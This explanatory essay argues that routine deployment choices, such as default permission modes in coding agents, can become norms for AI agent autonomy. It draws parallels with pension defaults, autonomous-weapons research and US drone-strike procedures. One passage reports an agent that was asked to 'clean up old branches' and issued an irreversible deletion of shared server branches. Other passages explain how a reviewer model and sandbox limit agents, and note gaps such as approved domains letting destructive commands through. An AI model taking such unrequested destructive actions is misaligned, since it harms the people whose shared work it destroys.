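# How routine deployment choices set de facto norms for AI agent autonomy

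## Agents, defaults and norms: the basic ideas

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code, browsing websites, changing files or sending messages. Someone has to decide which of these actions it may take without asking a person first. So far, the companies that sell agents have made most of these decisions through their products' default settings, and users have made the rest by keeping or changing those settings, though laws could settle the matter instead. Some of the habits these choices create may become de facto norms, which guide conduct although no law, contract or formal standard states them. Telling which habits have become norms requires knowing how an agent's permissions work and how default settings affect the people who encounter them.

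### One task under three permission modes

A language model produces text. It acts only through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "run this command" or "change this line of this file". A surrounding program carries out each request and returns the result to the model. Before carrying out a request, the program can show a person the proposed action and wait for them to approve or reject it. This step is called a permission prompt. A permission mode is a setting that determines which tool calls run without a permission prompt.

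A developer might start Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a software project's folder and ask it to tidy the repository, which holds the project's files and the history of changes to them. A repository has branches, parallel versions where people try out work before merging it, and usually a shared copy on a server. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes, three of which matter most here. Under manual approval, a person approves most consequential actions one by one. Under automatic review, which Anthropic calls auto mode, a second AI model approves or blocks actions in the person's place. In bypass mode, actions run without approval from either.

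| Step in the tidying | Manual approval | Automatic review | Bypass mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the project's files | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Reformat a source file | Prompt | Runs, with no review | Runs |
| Install packages the project already lists | Prompt | Reviewer allows it by default | Runs |
| Delete old branches on the shared server | Prompt | Reviewer blocks it | Runs |
| Delete the user's entire home folder | Prompt | Reviewer decides | Prompt, unless the user has turned it off |

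The modes handle the branch deletion differently. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's own incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. Under manual approval, the developer sees the command and can refuse it, if they read it closely enough to notice that it affects the shared copy. Under automatic review, the second model blocks it because, according to Anthropic, the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. In bypass mode, the agent deletes the branches before anyone reviews the command.

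Automatic review follows a fixed order. The user's rules for particular commands apply first, with a few exceptions. Reads and edits inside the project folder are then allowed, apart from writes to a few protected locations, and everything else goes to the reviewing model. This model receives the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead it to a bad decision, or the contents of files and web pages, because these may contain instructions planted by an attacker. When an action is blocked, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the permission prompts return.

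The developer can also set limits in ordinary words. If they type "don't push", the reviewer is meant to block any attempt to send changes to the server. But the limit lasts only while that message stays in the transcript the reviewer reads, and the message can be lost when a long session is condensed. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which applies in every mode, including bypass.

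A sandbox, by contrast, is a technical boundary that limits the files and networks an agent can reach, regardless of what anyone has approved. In Claude Code, as Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains, the operating system enforces this boundary, so commands inside it can write only to the project folder and contact only approved internet domains. If the code server is not on the approved list, the branch deletion cannot reach it. If the developer has approved the server so that the agent can upload ordinary work, the deletion can get through too, because the filter checks the destination and not what the command does there. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only inside isolated environments with no internet access. The branch example shows why, since an isolated environment that protects the developer's laptop does not protect a shared server that the agent can still log in to.

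OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the equivalent page for the coding agent Codex, also distinguishes what the agent can technically do from when it must ask, but sets the boundary of unsupervised action in a different place. For a project under version control, it recommends a setting in which the agent edits files and runs commands inside the project folder unprompted, within a sandbox that has no network access, and asks only when it needs to go outside the sandbox. Under manual approval, Claude Code would therefore ask before reformatting a file, while Codex with this setting would not. Codex does protect the folder that stores the repository's history, so the agent must ask to leave the sandbox even to delete a local branch. By default the request goes to the user, but a setting called Auto-review sends it to a second agent instead.

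### Autonomy belongs to the deployment

Autonomy here means how far a model acts without human direction or approval. It varies across the columns of the table above even when the model is the same, so nobody can say how autonomous a model is without specifying the settings, tools and surroundings in which it runs.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) give the fullest statement of this view in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement" and distinguish it from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which grows with the tools an agent has. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs unattended in the background all day has less agency and more autonomy than one that has many tools but keeps stopping for feedback.

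Their scale has five levels, each named for the role left to the user. To illustrate it, they keep the model, tools and computer constant and give the agent a single request, for help researching how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

- L1, operator: the user plans and drives the work. The agent suggests search queries or summarises a report when the user asks.
- L2, collaborator: user and agent plan together and work in parallel. The user can edit the agent's plan directly and take over any of its tasks.
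- L3, consultant: the agent plans and leads, and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take the controls.
- L4, approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or has reached an action that requires sign-off. Where an L3 agent would ask what the report should look like, an L4 agent picks a format and asks for confirmation.
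- L5, observer: the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

Scales of this kind are old. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five levels to sort companies' internal agents by risk, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. It also cites the levels of driving automation as a scale that became a basis for regulation and industry practice.

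Permission modes fit the five levels only roughly. A person who approves every command is an approver in name, but their constant involvement resembles L1, where the agent may propose actions but carries out none until the user agrees. Bypass mode comes close to L5, except that the user can still interrupt and redirect the agent. Under automatic review, the person becomes more like an observer while a model does the approving. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever made the original request, so that model is not the user. Because the scale is based on the user's role, it has no obvious place for a reviewer that is neither user nor agent.

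Feng and colleagues' central argument is that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and that capability does not dictate the choice. A developer can require a highly capable agent to consult its user before each step, or let a weak one run unattended if its task is narrow enough. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the five levels with a scale by Morris and colleagues, in which autonomy increases as AI systems become more capable and more general. The two views conflict less than they seem to. Capability limits which levels are sensible for a given task, because nobody gains from leaving an agent alone with work it cannot do, but the developer still has to choose among those levels.

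Autonomy is harder to separate from capability when it is measured. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes testing an agent first without help and then with increasing help, and assigning it the level at which it reaches a set threshold of success. But an agent can fail without help either because its designers made it wait for a person or because it is not capable enough, and the test result alone does not distinguish the two. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, avoid this problem by inspecting the code that surrounds the model and scoring it for impact and oversight, without running the agent. This method treats autonomy as a property of the deployment.

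No permission mode can change whether an action can be undone. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, determined by what the tool does and what a rollback would require. Deleting the shared branches is equally final in all three columns, and the mode determines only who, if anyone, considers that beforehand.

### Why defaults matter

Most users never choose how much autonomy to give an agent, so they get the default, which is the setting that applies when nobody chooses another. Claude Code's configuration files still call manual approval `default`, although in the newest versions terminal sessions start in auto mode unless someone has arranged otherwise.

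Researchers usually give three reasons why people stay with a default. One is inertia, because keeping it takes no effort. Another is implied endorsement, because people assume that whoever set the default thinks it is a good option. The third is that people use the default as a reference point and give the losses from changing it more weight than the gains. Agent developers openly endorse their defaults. Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, called manual approval "a safe default", and the commands that switch off all checks in Claude Code and Codex have "dangerously" in their names.

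The classic field evidence comes from pensions. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a large American health care and insurance company that changed how staff joined its 401(k) plan, a workplace retirement savings account. Until April 1998, employees had to sign up. After that, the company automatically enrolled new employees at 3% of pay in a low-risk fund, and they could opt out or change the terms at any time. Madrian and Shea compared employees hired in the year before the change with those hired in the year after, both at 3 to 15 months of service. Participation was 37% without automatic enrolment and 86% with it. The company also dropped a one-year waiting period on the same day, which might have explained part of the gap, but in a separate comparison Madrian and Shea found that earlier eligibility made almost no difference (49.4% participation against 48.7%).

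The default also affected how much people saved. Among participants who had joined automatically, 76% contributed exactly 3% of pay, a rate that only around a tenth of earlier participants had picked. Many of them would otherwise have saved nothing, but Madrian and Shea calculated that if the default had drawn in only such people, about 53% of the new employees would have been at 3%. The actual figure was 65%, so the default led roughly one new employee in eight to contribute 3% when they would otherwise have chosen another rate. Average contributions among participants fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. Madrian and Shea attribute the pattern partly to inertia and partly to employees who took the default for investment advice. For agent settings, this implies that a default can sway people who would have made a considered choice of their own, as well as those with no view.

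Researchers have tested defaults well beyond one company's pension plan. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants, all comparing an option that people had to opt into with the same option preselected. Preselection raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, that was about 27 percentage points, a large effect for such a small change.

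Results varied widely around the average. Forty-six were positive, ten showed no significant effect and two were negative, and almost none of this variation was sampling noise. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and tended to be smaller for environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues also had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design would trigger each of the three mechanisms. Higher ratings for endorsement and the reference point predicted larger effects, but higher ratings for ease did not. This is weak evidence against inertia, because the ratings were rough and few of the studies had varied how hard it was to opt out. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) likewise describes recent findings as smaller and less consistent than the famous early ones.

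None of this research concerned AI agents, and the analogy with pensions is limited. Savers don't have to do anything more once their savings rate is set, whereas manual approval repeatedly interrupts users. The interruptions give users a reason to change the default that pension savers didn't have, and many users of coding agents have changed it. Inertia should be stronger when the default requires no action from users, as with automatic review, but the pension data don't test this prediction.

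### Habit, norm and rule

Suppose that most developers at a company run their agents under automatic review. This shows only that the behaviour is common, since each developer may simply have kept the default setting.

A practice becomes a de facto norm when people share an understanding that it is the appropriate way to work. Such a norm shows in how others react when someone departs from it. If a developer switches to bypass mode on a machine connected to live customer data and colleagues want to know why, a norm exists even though nobody has written it down. It becomes a formal rule once the company puts it in its security policy or a regulator puts it in a statute. Administrators can also remove bypass mode from Claude Code altogether, but a technical block is weak evidence of a norm, because it prevents the conduct whether or not anyone thinks it improper.

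Four tests separate these cases:

1. The spread test: is the conduct widespread?
2. The propriety test: do people treat it as proper, and ask for reasons when others depart from it?
3. The copying test: do other organisations adopt it?
4. The baseline test: do formal rules take it as their starting point?

The 3% pension contribution can be used to try out these tests. It easily passes the spread test. On copying, Madrian and Shea cite a survey of 14 companies with automatic enrolment in which 71% had chosen the same 3%, although common advisers may explain this as much as imitation does. On the baseline test, Jachimowicz and colleagues link the study to later legislation on opt-out enrolment for US federal employees, which is evidence about automatic enrolment more than about the 3% rate. The evidence does not show that the rate passes the propriety test. Employees took the default as advice,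 which people can ignore without owing anyone an explanation, and the company recorded what its staff contributed but not what they expected of one another. The 3% rate was very common, but this evidence is not enough to call it a norm.

The same gap is likely to appear with AI agents, since the tests require different kinds of evidence. Usage logs can settle the spread test, and a vendor can change the result within weeks by shipping a new default. Evidence of propriety comes from the excuses people offer after an accident, what a manager or customer demands to know, and whether people treat "it was in bypass mode" as an explanation or an admission. Some scholars hold that routine practice alone produces this sense of propriety, without debate or declaration. If they are right, a high score on the spread test is an early stage of a norm, but otherwise it may only ever reflect which setting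 came first.

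## The theory that routine practice makes norms, 1998 to 2025

The idea that routine practice can create norms comes from International Relations, the academic study of world politics. Scholars in that field proposed it to correct an older account, in which norms exist because somebody campaigned for them.

### Norms through advocacy

The best-known version of the older account is the norm "life cycle". *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes three stages by which states come to accept new norms: emergence, cascade and internalisation.

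During emergence, people they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments to behave differently. "Norms do not appear out of thin air," they write. One of their examples is Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Dunant wanted a treaty to protect wounded soldiers and medical staff. To get it, he and his colleagues had to overcome an existing norm under which commanders treated captured medics and their supplies as spoils of war.

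If enough states accept the new norm, a cascade follows. Governments adopt it quickly, even without pressure at home, because they want legitimacy, conformity and esteem. Finnemore and Sikkink report that this rarely happens before a third of states have adopted the norm, and that some states' support matters more than others'. A ban on land mines, for example, needs support from countries that make or use them. Only twenty states adopted women's suffrage between 1848, when American campaigners met at Seneca Falls, and 1930, but some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Internalisation comes last, when a norm is so familiar that hardly anyone debates it.

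Finnemore and Sikkink identify a norm by praise, blame and justification, the same kind of evidence used in the propriety test. When the US government explained why it had to keep using land mines in Korea, the explanation was evidence of an emerging norm against mines, even though American conduct had not changed. This approach misses fully internalised norms because they provoke no reaction. From the outside, such a norm can look just like a habit that nobody has thought about.

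This account centres on advocates, but it leaves some room for routine. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that habit may consolidate a norm after the cascade. They cite an older theory of European integration, in which officials who kept working together on technical tasks would come to trust one another and eventually share norms. More generally, they write, new procedures can produce a "gradual and inadvertent" convergence. They gave this idea one paragraph, and two decades later other scholars built a theory around a similar idea.

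### Norms through practice

Those scholars were writing about autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. States had been discussing such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 and could not agree even on a definition. Meanwhile, armed forces and manufacturers kept building, testing and using weapons with autonomous features. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) asked how this activity was affecting norms.

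They make two criticisms of the life cycle and the research that followed it. One is that this work treats norms almost entirely as products of open debate. Even studies of chemical and nuclear weapons tend to start with the arguments that followed their use, and pass over how the users came to see some uses as appropriate.

The other criticism is that researchers have looked mostly at fundamental norms, such as human rights or the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons, which concern what is morally right. Bode and Huelss add procedural norms, which concern what works or counts as proper procedure inside an organisation. In an army these include efficiency, obedience to orders and defeating the enemy. A unit can follow correct procedure even when no one outside the army thinks the result is right.

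The political scientist Antje Wiener had earlier placed standardised procedures at the bottom of a hierarchy of norms, where they carry out fundamental norms and attract little ethical dispute. Bode and Huelss argue that procedures can also shape fundamental norms. Fundamental norms are general, so "humans must control the use of force" does not specify how long an operator should have to decide or what the screen should show. Whoever writes the operating procedure settles those details, and so gives the norm much of its content. The lack of dispute may even make procedures more powerful, since fewer outsiders are watching.

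Bode and Huelss explain how an efficient practice comes to be seen as appropriate by borrowing a distinction between a "logic of consequences", in which people weigh results, and a "logic of appropriateness", in which they do what someone in their position ought to do. A navy may automate a task because people are too slow at it. Years later, automating the task may be what a responsible navy does, and leaving it to a person may look reckless. The change is easiest where the public already shares the organisation's goal, such as protecting the country's own troops. Bode and Huelss cite US drone strikes as a case where this change has already happened.

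Bode and Huelss claim only that the practices they describe create a status quo that is hard to challenge later. They agree that these practices fall well short of customary international law, which requires a general practice that states accept as law.

Bode and Huelss do not number the stages of the process, but their article and Bode's later work describe a sequence that a warship's missile defences can illustrate:

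1. Design choice. Engineers conclude that a crew cannot react in time to a low-flying missile. They automate detection and tracking and leave the operator a brief chance to intervene. Their reasons are practical, and none of them needs to hold a view on the proper role of humans in war.
2. Training. The navy teaches crews to work with the system as built, including when to trust it and when to step in. Finnemore and Sikkink had already observed that professional training teaches people what to value as well as what to do.
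3. Repeated use. Crews perform the routine until it is the recognised way of doing the job. Once one navy has an apparent advantage, its rivals have a reason to copy it.
4. A sense of normality. Supervising a machine comes to seem like what an air defence operator does. This resembles the normalisation of deviance, in which people stop noticing departures from a safety rule, except that here there need never have been a rule.
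5. A baseline for later debate. By the time diplomats discuss how much human control is enough, many states own systems that embody an answer. Anyone who proposes a stricter standard has to explain what is wrong with equipment those states have relied on for decades.

The sequence depends most on the move from repeated use to a standard. Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, separates two things repetition might produce: normality, in which something appears normal because a group keeps doing it, and normativity, which involves ideas of what ought to happen and what is just. A habit needs only normality, so the theory has to show that practice produces normativity too.

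Bode also distinguishes two processes through which norms form. In the practice-based process, people shape norms by designing weapons, training personnel and operating the equipment, mostly out of public view. In the public-deliberative process, they openly propose and debate norms, as states do in the Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The 2018 article mainly argued that the practice-based process exists, while Bode's 2023 article examines how the two processes interact.

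Procedural norms can also work against greater autonomy, so it is not inevitable. Bode and Huelss point out that armed forces are organised around control, and that the US military cancelled several autonomous weapons programmes after spending heavily on them. They cite an account of those programmes that found a "cultural disinclination" to let software decide on attacks.

### Air defence operators become supervisors

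Most of the evidence comes from AutoNorms, a project that Bode has led since August 2020 with funding from the EU's European Research Council. It mainly studies air defence systems because they are among the oldest and most widespread weapons with automated targeting. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) cites an estimate that 89 states operate them.

Engineers began adding autonomous technology to these systems in the 1960s, when existing defences seemed too slow for low-flying anti-ship missiles. By the late 1970s the US Navy had Phalanx, a ship-mounted gun system with fully automatic tracking and targeting. In the French-made Crotale, software handles every decision in detecting and tracking a target, and the operator has limited time to override the software's choice of sensor.

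In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode and Watts catalogue the automated and autonomous features of 28 air defence systems from around the world. They conclude that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision, and that their remaining job is "minimal but impossibly complex". Bode describes three difficulties with this job. Operators may have nothing useful to do for long periods, then have to act at once without a good picture of the situation. The systems are so complex that operators can misread what the machine is doing. And operators often have only a couple of seconds to decide whether to authorise an attack.

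These difficulties contributed to several disasters. The analysis covers three airliners that air defence systems shot down: Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. It also covers two cases in which the American Patriot system fired on friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In all five cases, people were part of the system but did not prevent the outcome.

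In this theory, the reaction to such failures matters more than the failures. Specialists in human-machine interaction recognise the problem, Bode and Watts report, and armed forces have changed some operating practices. But Bode and Watts found no broader reconsideration of whether to keep automating. They interpret this as tacit acceptance of an unspoken norm that a reduced role for the operator is good enough.

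Researchers cannot watch crews train or fight, least of all in Russia or China. In the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode describes relying on public documents, informal conversations and comparisons with similar civilian technology. More people spoke up and more reports appeared after failures, so the record is fullest for the occasions when something went wrong and thin on what crews regard as proper on an ordinary day. The catalogue of 28 systems depends less on failures because it covers designs as well as accidents, but researchers can learn little from designs about what anyone thinks is right.

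### Loitering munitions and the Kargu-2

Fast missiles give every navy the same reason to automate air defence, whether or not anyone considers automation appropriate, so no norm is needed to explain it. A reduced human role would be better evidence for the theory if it also appeared in weapons that do not have to react within seconds.

Loitering munitions come closer to such a test. These are uncrewed aircraft that hover over an area, use sensors to detect a target, crash into it and explode. Manufacturers have developed them since the 1980s, and at least 15 armed forces have them. The anti-personnel models that Bode and Watts examined could stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours and had ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. The crew may not know the exact target at launch, so the strike can come long after the decision to launch and far from where it was made.

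Most manufacturers say that a person either authorises or supervises attacks. According to Bode, though, many of these weapons seem to have a latent ability to attack without human assessment. She argues that armed forces' use of them shows the same acceptance of reduced control. This inference is weaker than the one about air defence, because crews may not regularly use a latent ability. There is again a practical explanation too, since enemies can jam the link between an aircraft and its operator.

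The dispute over the Kargu-2, a loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM, shows how hard it is to establish what a weapon did. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya described it as a lethal autonomous weapon. According to Bode, the panel reported that forces linked to the Libyan government had used it in March 2020 to attack militias without human supervision. STM replied that an operator carries out the weapon's missions in full, "in line with the Man-in-the-Loop principle". But before the report appeared, the company had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", and publicity had mentioned possible facial recognition. Bode does not establish which description fits the strikes in Libya.

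STM's reply is evidence of a norm by Finnemore and Sikkink's criterion. STM had promoted autonomy as a selling point but defended itself by pointing to a human operator, which suggests it expected its audience to care about human control. This supports the publicly debated norm more than the unspoken one. But STM also presented the operator's role as a complete answer, which is the kind of answer the theory predicts.

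Bode's third type of system is software that analyses data and suggests targets or courses of action, leaving the final decision to a person. It is the nearest military equivalent of a permission prompt. Bode argues that people using such software may trust its output over their own judgement, and that the faster pace it creates leaves them less time to judge for themselves.

### What AutoNorms found, and how states responded

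CORDIS's *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, an official summary of the project up to January 2025, reports the central finding that a minimal norm of human control has emerged from practice. Under this norm, people have a reduced role in specific decisions to use force, and that role is considered "appropriate" and "normal". No state set out to create the norm, which in Bode's account built up over decades through many separate decisions about how to design and use weapons.

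Meanwhile, public deliberation also produced a norm. The guiding principles that the Geneva group adopted in 2019, the call to action from an international summit in 2023 and a US political declaration of the same year all endorse some form of human oversight or responsible human-machine interaction. Bode calls human control a soft legal norm, meaning one that rests on voluntary commitments. The documents don't specify how much control is enough, and Bode argues that practice had already supplied an answer.

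AutoNorms identified three ways in which participants in the Geneva debate dealt with existing weapons:

- They ignored them.
- They distanced them from the debate, by arguing that weapons with human operators raise different questions from autonomous weapons.
- They acknowledged them with approval, as examples of "best practices".

No one who gave these responses examined whether the operator of an existing system really has control. The distancing response also narrowed the debate. If the presence of an operator is enough to exclude a weapon from the debate, then air defence systems cannot be used as evidence that an operator may have very little control.

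Bode recommends that states say what each person involved in human control is supposed to achieve, such as preserving accountability, catching errors or slowing a decision down, and then change their practices to match. A follow-up project, AutoPractices, was due to finish an operational toolkit by December 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025).

### A norm or only a habit?

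Critics can accept everything AutoNorms found about operators and still doubt that it found a norm. Air defence clearly passes the spread test. It may pass the copying test, although states that buy similar equipment to meet similar threats can adopt similar practices without imitating one another's standards. Propriety is harder to show, because an unspoken norm leaves little of the praise, blame and justification that Finnemore and Sikkink look for, and states may be silent for other reasons, such as military secrecy or lack of interest.

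In *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics* (2025), Bernstein, Glas and Laurence are sympathetic to practice theory and include Bode and Huelss among those who have usefully connected it with research on norms. But they insist on keeping practices and norms separate as concepts, because if practices are normative by definition, a researcher cannot notice when conduct and norms move in different directions. Their example is that states have largely stopped declaring war since the Second World War, yet the formal rules on declaring war have not changed to match.

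They describe four ways in which norms and practices can interact. The two may reinforce each other, so that little changes. People may alter a practice by accident, without meaning to challenge any norm. A new way of doing a job competently may open a gap between practice and norm that nobody openly acknowledges. Or people may contest a norm deliberately. The unacknowledged gap offers a rival explanation of the air defence evidence. Perhaps no new norm has formed, and states still hold the norm that people should control the use of force but use equipment that no longer meets it.

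The best reply is that in Geneva some states presented existing systems as best practices, which is a judgement about what is proper. A state that merely had a bad habit might have kept quiet about it or made excuses. Distancing is also some evidence of a norm, because states that did it offered the human operator as a justification. Ignoring the systems isn't evidence either way. The case for a norm therefore depends mainly on how many states openly approved, which the published summaries do not report.

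Bode and Watts also define norms broadly enough to include what one group considers suitable in one setting, even without wider approval. By that definition, a standard shared by air defence crews and their commanders would count as a procedural norm, whether or not it spread further.

### From procedure to public norm

Commander Jason Highley, a US Navy officer, made the fullest published challenge on that question in his review of *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022), the later book in which Bode and Huelss develop the theory. In the review, which Air University Press published under the book's title, Highley credits the book with an original idea but finds the links between procedures and public norms unclear. He thinks the heavy attention to legal debates obscures them further.

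The 2018 article is open to this criticism because Bode and Huelss state its crucial step only as a possibility. They write that what is efficient "could" become the standard of what is right, and that readers "can easily imagine" a procedural standard spreading to the public. They presented the article as the outline of a research programme, which does not have to prove its conclusion. Bode's 2023 study goes further by tracing what participants in the Geneva debate did with existing practice. She found that they failed to scrutinise it, which is weaker than finding that they adopted its standard. A treaty or official policy that set its requirement for human control at the level of existing air defence systems would be much stronger evidence.

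Highley also disputes the air defence cases. He argues that human error was the root cause of all five failures, so they provide little evidence about autonomy and may even support it, since a machine might have avoided the mistake. He objects that the book ignores the far more numerous successes. He also doubts that the systems are fully autonomous. Aegis, an air defence system used on American warships, engages targets only as people have instructed it to, its crew can leave automatic mode at any time, and it can produce a clear record of why it acted.

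Bode and Huelss reply that the label "human error" hides how people and machines fail together. They cite the "moral crumple zone", in which blame falls on a person who had little control over an automated system, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. An operator who has seconds to judge a machine's output may well make the final mistake, but the design and the training put the operator in that position. This is a good answer to the claim that the cases have nothing to do with automation, but it does not show that automation caused any particular failure, which would require reconstructing each case in detail.

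An air defence system's successes matter less for this theory than for a debate about safety. A system can intercept a missile correctly while its operator contributes almost nothing, so a good record does not show that the operator had control. Bode and Watts describe these systems as "not completely autonomous" because a human operator remains in control, and they ask how much that control amounts to.

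Highley's remarks on Aegis raise a harder problem, because they place control in the instructions that people give beforehand. Nathan Wood, a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, similarly argues that limits and targeting parameters set in advance can preserve both control and clear responsibility, even when a weapon operates with no human input at the moment of attack. If he is right, a smaller role for the operator need not mean less human control, because people may have exercised much of that control earlier.

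Bode and Watts accept that design and limits on use are part of control, but they regard the interaction between operator and machine as decisive because only there can someone judge the particular attack. To do so, they argue, an operator must understand the situation and how the system selects targets, and be able to question the machine's output. The disagreement also applies to AI agents, where a person may set firm limits in advance or approve each action as it comes. If limits replace some approvals, an observer who counts only approvals will conclude that control has shrunk, while someone else may conclude that it has moved to the limits.

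Highley raises a further objection, about legitimacy. He thinks Bode and Huelss treat procedural norms as inferior to norms that people have debated, and he notes that engineers' habit of fixing weapons through better technology may itself be a procedural norm, one that corrects faults faster than diplomacy does. The objection has some force against the recommendations, because a norm can form without debate and still be good, but it doesn't affect the descriptive claim that routine practice makes norms. Bode defends the recommendations by arguing that decisions about human control are ethical choices, which policymakers should make openly instead of accepting whatever results from the equipment already acquired.

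### Could evidence count against the theory?

A theory of unspoken norms can be hard to test because almost any outcome can be made to fit it, unless researchers say in advance what they expect. They can treat officials' defence of a practice as evidence of a norm, and officials' silence as a possible sign that the norm is now taken for granted. They can also attribute an army's decision to automate a task to a procedural norm of efficiency, then attribute the programme's cancellation to a procedural norm of control.

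Some historical cases fit the theory poorly. Armies used chemical weapons in the First World War, and states later prohibited them. States banned blinding lasers before the weapons were fully operational, so deliberation came first. Bode and Huelss discuss both cases in their book, and neither refutes them, because they do not claim that practice always determines the norm. But the cases rule out the stronger theory that whatever armed forces do for long enough becomes accepted.

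The surviving claim is conditional, which makes it easier to test. According to AutoNorms, how norms form depends on whether, and how, public debate addresses the understandings that practice has already produced. If people don't publicly debate a practice, its standard should reappear in later rules. If they do, later rules may or may not adopt it. The theory would be less credible if rule-makers regularly ignored long-established practices that nobody had challenged, or if operators and commanders consistently described their reduced role as a regrettable necessity rather than the proper way to work. It would also be less credible if the reduced role disappeared wherever speed and unreliable communications stopped requiring it.

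Such tests are difficult to run on armed forces, which keep much of their training and many of their operating rules secret. Companies that sell AI agents publish more. They date their product releases, document their default settings and often explain why they change them, and their users complain in public. Researchers can use these records to check whether a default came before or after the argument for it, and whether people who once called the default convenient later called it responsible.

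## 2001 to 2025: drone strikes away from battlefields

The American drone programme began in secret, but lawsuits, leaks and official speeches later revealed many of its internal rules. Most of the documents are dated, so researchers can check whether the strikes or the rules came first. The relevant strikes are targeted killings, in which a state sets out to kill selected people it does not hold in custody. These are hard to justify away from a battlefield because the United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another, with self-defence as the main exception. Much of the legal argument therefore concerns how imminent an attack must be before a state may strike first.

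### Strikes first, reasons later

In July 2001 the US ambassador to Israel, Martin Indyk, publicly opposed Israel's targeted killings of Palestinians and called them extrajudicial. Currier (2023), in *After Action*, dates the first publicly known American drone strike to 7 October 2001. That strike took place in Afghanistan, where the United States was at war. The first known strike away from a battlefield killed six people in a car in Yemen in November 2002, and the CIA began a drone campaign in Pakistan in 2004.

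No published American rule set out when such killings were allowed. The best-known related rule was President Ford's 1976 ban on assassination, issued after a Senate inquiry exposed CIA plots against foreign leaders. Government lawyers held that killing an enemy in self-defence was not assassination.

The programme grew for years before officials defended it in any detail. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, gave the first full public justification in March 2010, more than seven years after the Yemen strike. He relied on the armed conflict with al-Qaeda and the right of self-defence. The practice came well before any public rule, although secret legal advice may have preceded particular strikes. The Director of National Intelligence later counted 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities between 2009 and 2015.

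In May 2013 President Obama approved the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), a secret document known as the Presidential Policy Guidance. The White House published a short summary, *U.S. Policy Standards and Procedures for the Use of Force*, which described the new standards as formalising and strengthening a process officials already followed. Some standards were already in place, and others would be introduced over time.

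Congress followed in December 2013 with a law that required the Pentagon to explain how it chose targets but did not set a procedure for choosing them. In response, the Department of Defense's *Report on Process of Determining Targets of Lethal or Capture Operations* described the president's guidance. The administration released most of that guidance in August 2016, when a lawsuit threatened to force its release. The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016) found that the guidance added little to what officials had already said about who could be killed, or on what intelligence.

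President Trump replaced the guidance with *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). Obama's rules had required the target to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans. Trump's required only that the target's group pose such a threat or be fighting the United States, and that removing the target be reasonably necessary to the effort against the group. They also let officials approve a whole campaign in advance. President Biden restored White House approval of strikes in January 2021 and issued the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* in 2022. Both presidents generally set their rules before the strikes those rules governed, but they were adjusting an established routine.

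CBS News reported in February 2025 that Trump had lifted Biden's limits. That September, US forces again acted before any rule was settled when they began destroying boats that they said were carrying drugs from Venezuela. Two days after the first attack, Trump claimed self-defence in a letter to Congress. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Israel, Russia, and United States Are Testing Boundaries Global Order* objects that the United States was not at war with Venezuela, that Congress had not authorised the attack, and that governments had not historically treated drug smuggling as an imminent threat.

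### How procedures carried the standard

Under the 2013 guidance, a name reached the target list in stages:

1. An agency that carried out strikes nominated someone. It prepared a profile, which had to note gaps and contradictions in the intelligence, and its chief lawyer confirmed that the person was a lawful target.
2. The National Counterterrorism Center, which pools intelligence from across the government, wrote its own assessment. Lawyers from other departments were consulted too.
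3. The deputy heads of the main security departments considered whether the person met the standard and whether anything short of killing would work.
4. If the department heads all agreed, the head of the nominating agency could approve the killing after informing the president. The president decided if they disagreed or if the target was an American.
5. Officials reviewed every name on the list once a year.

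Even after approval, officials could carry out a particular strike only if they had "near certainty" that the target was present and that no non-combatant would be injured or killed. They also had to judge that capture was not feasible, that the local government could not or would not deal with the threat, and that no other reasonable option existed. The president could approve lawful exceptions.

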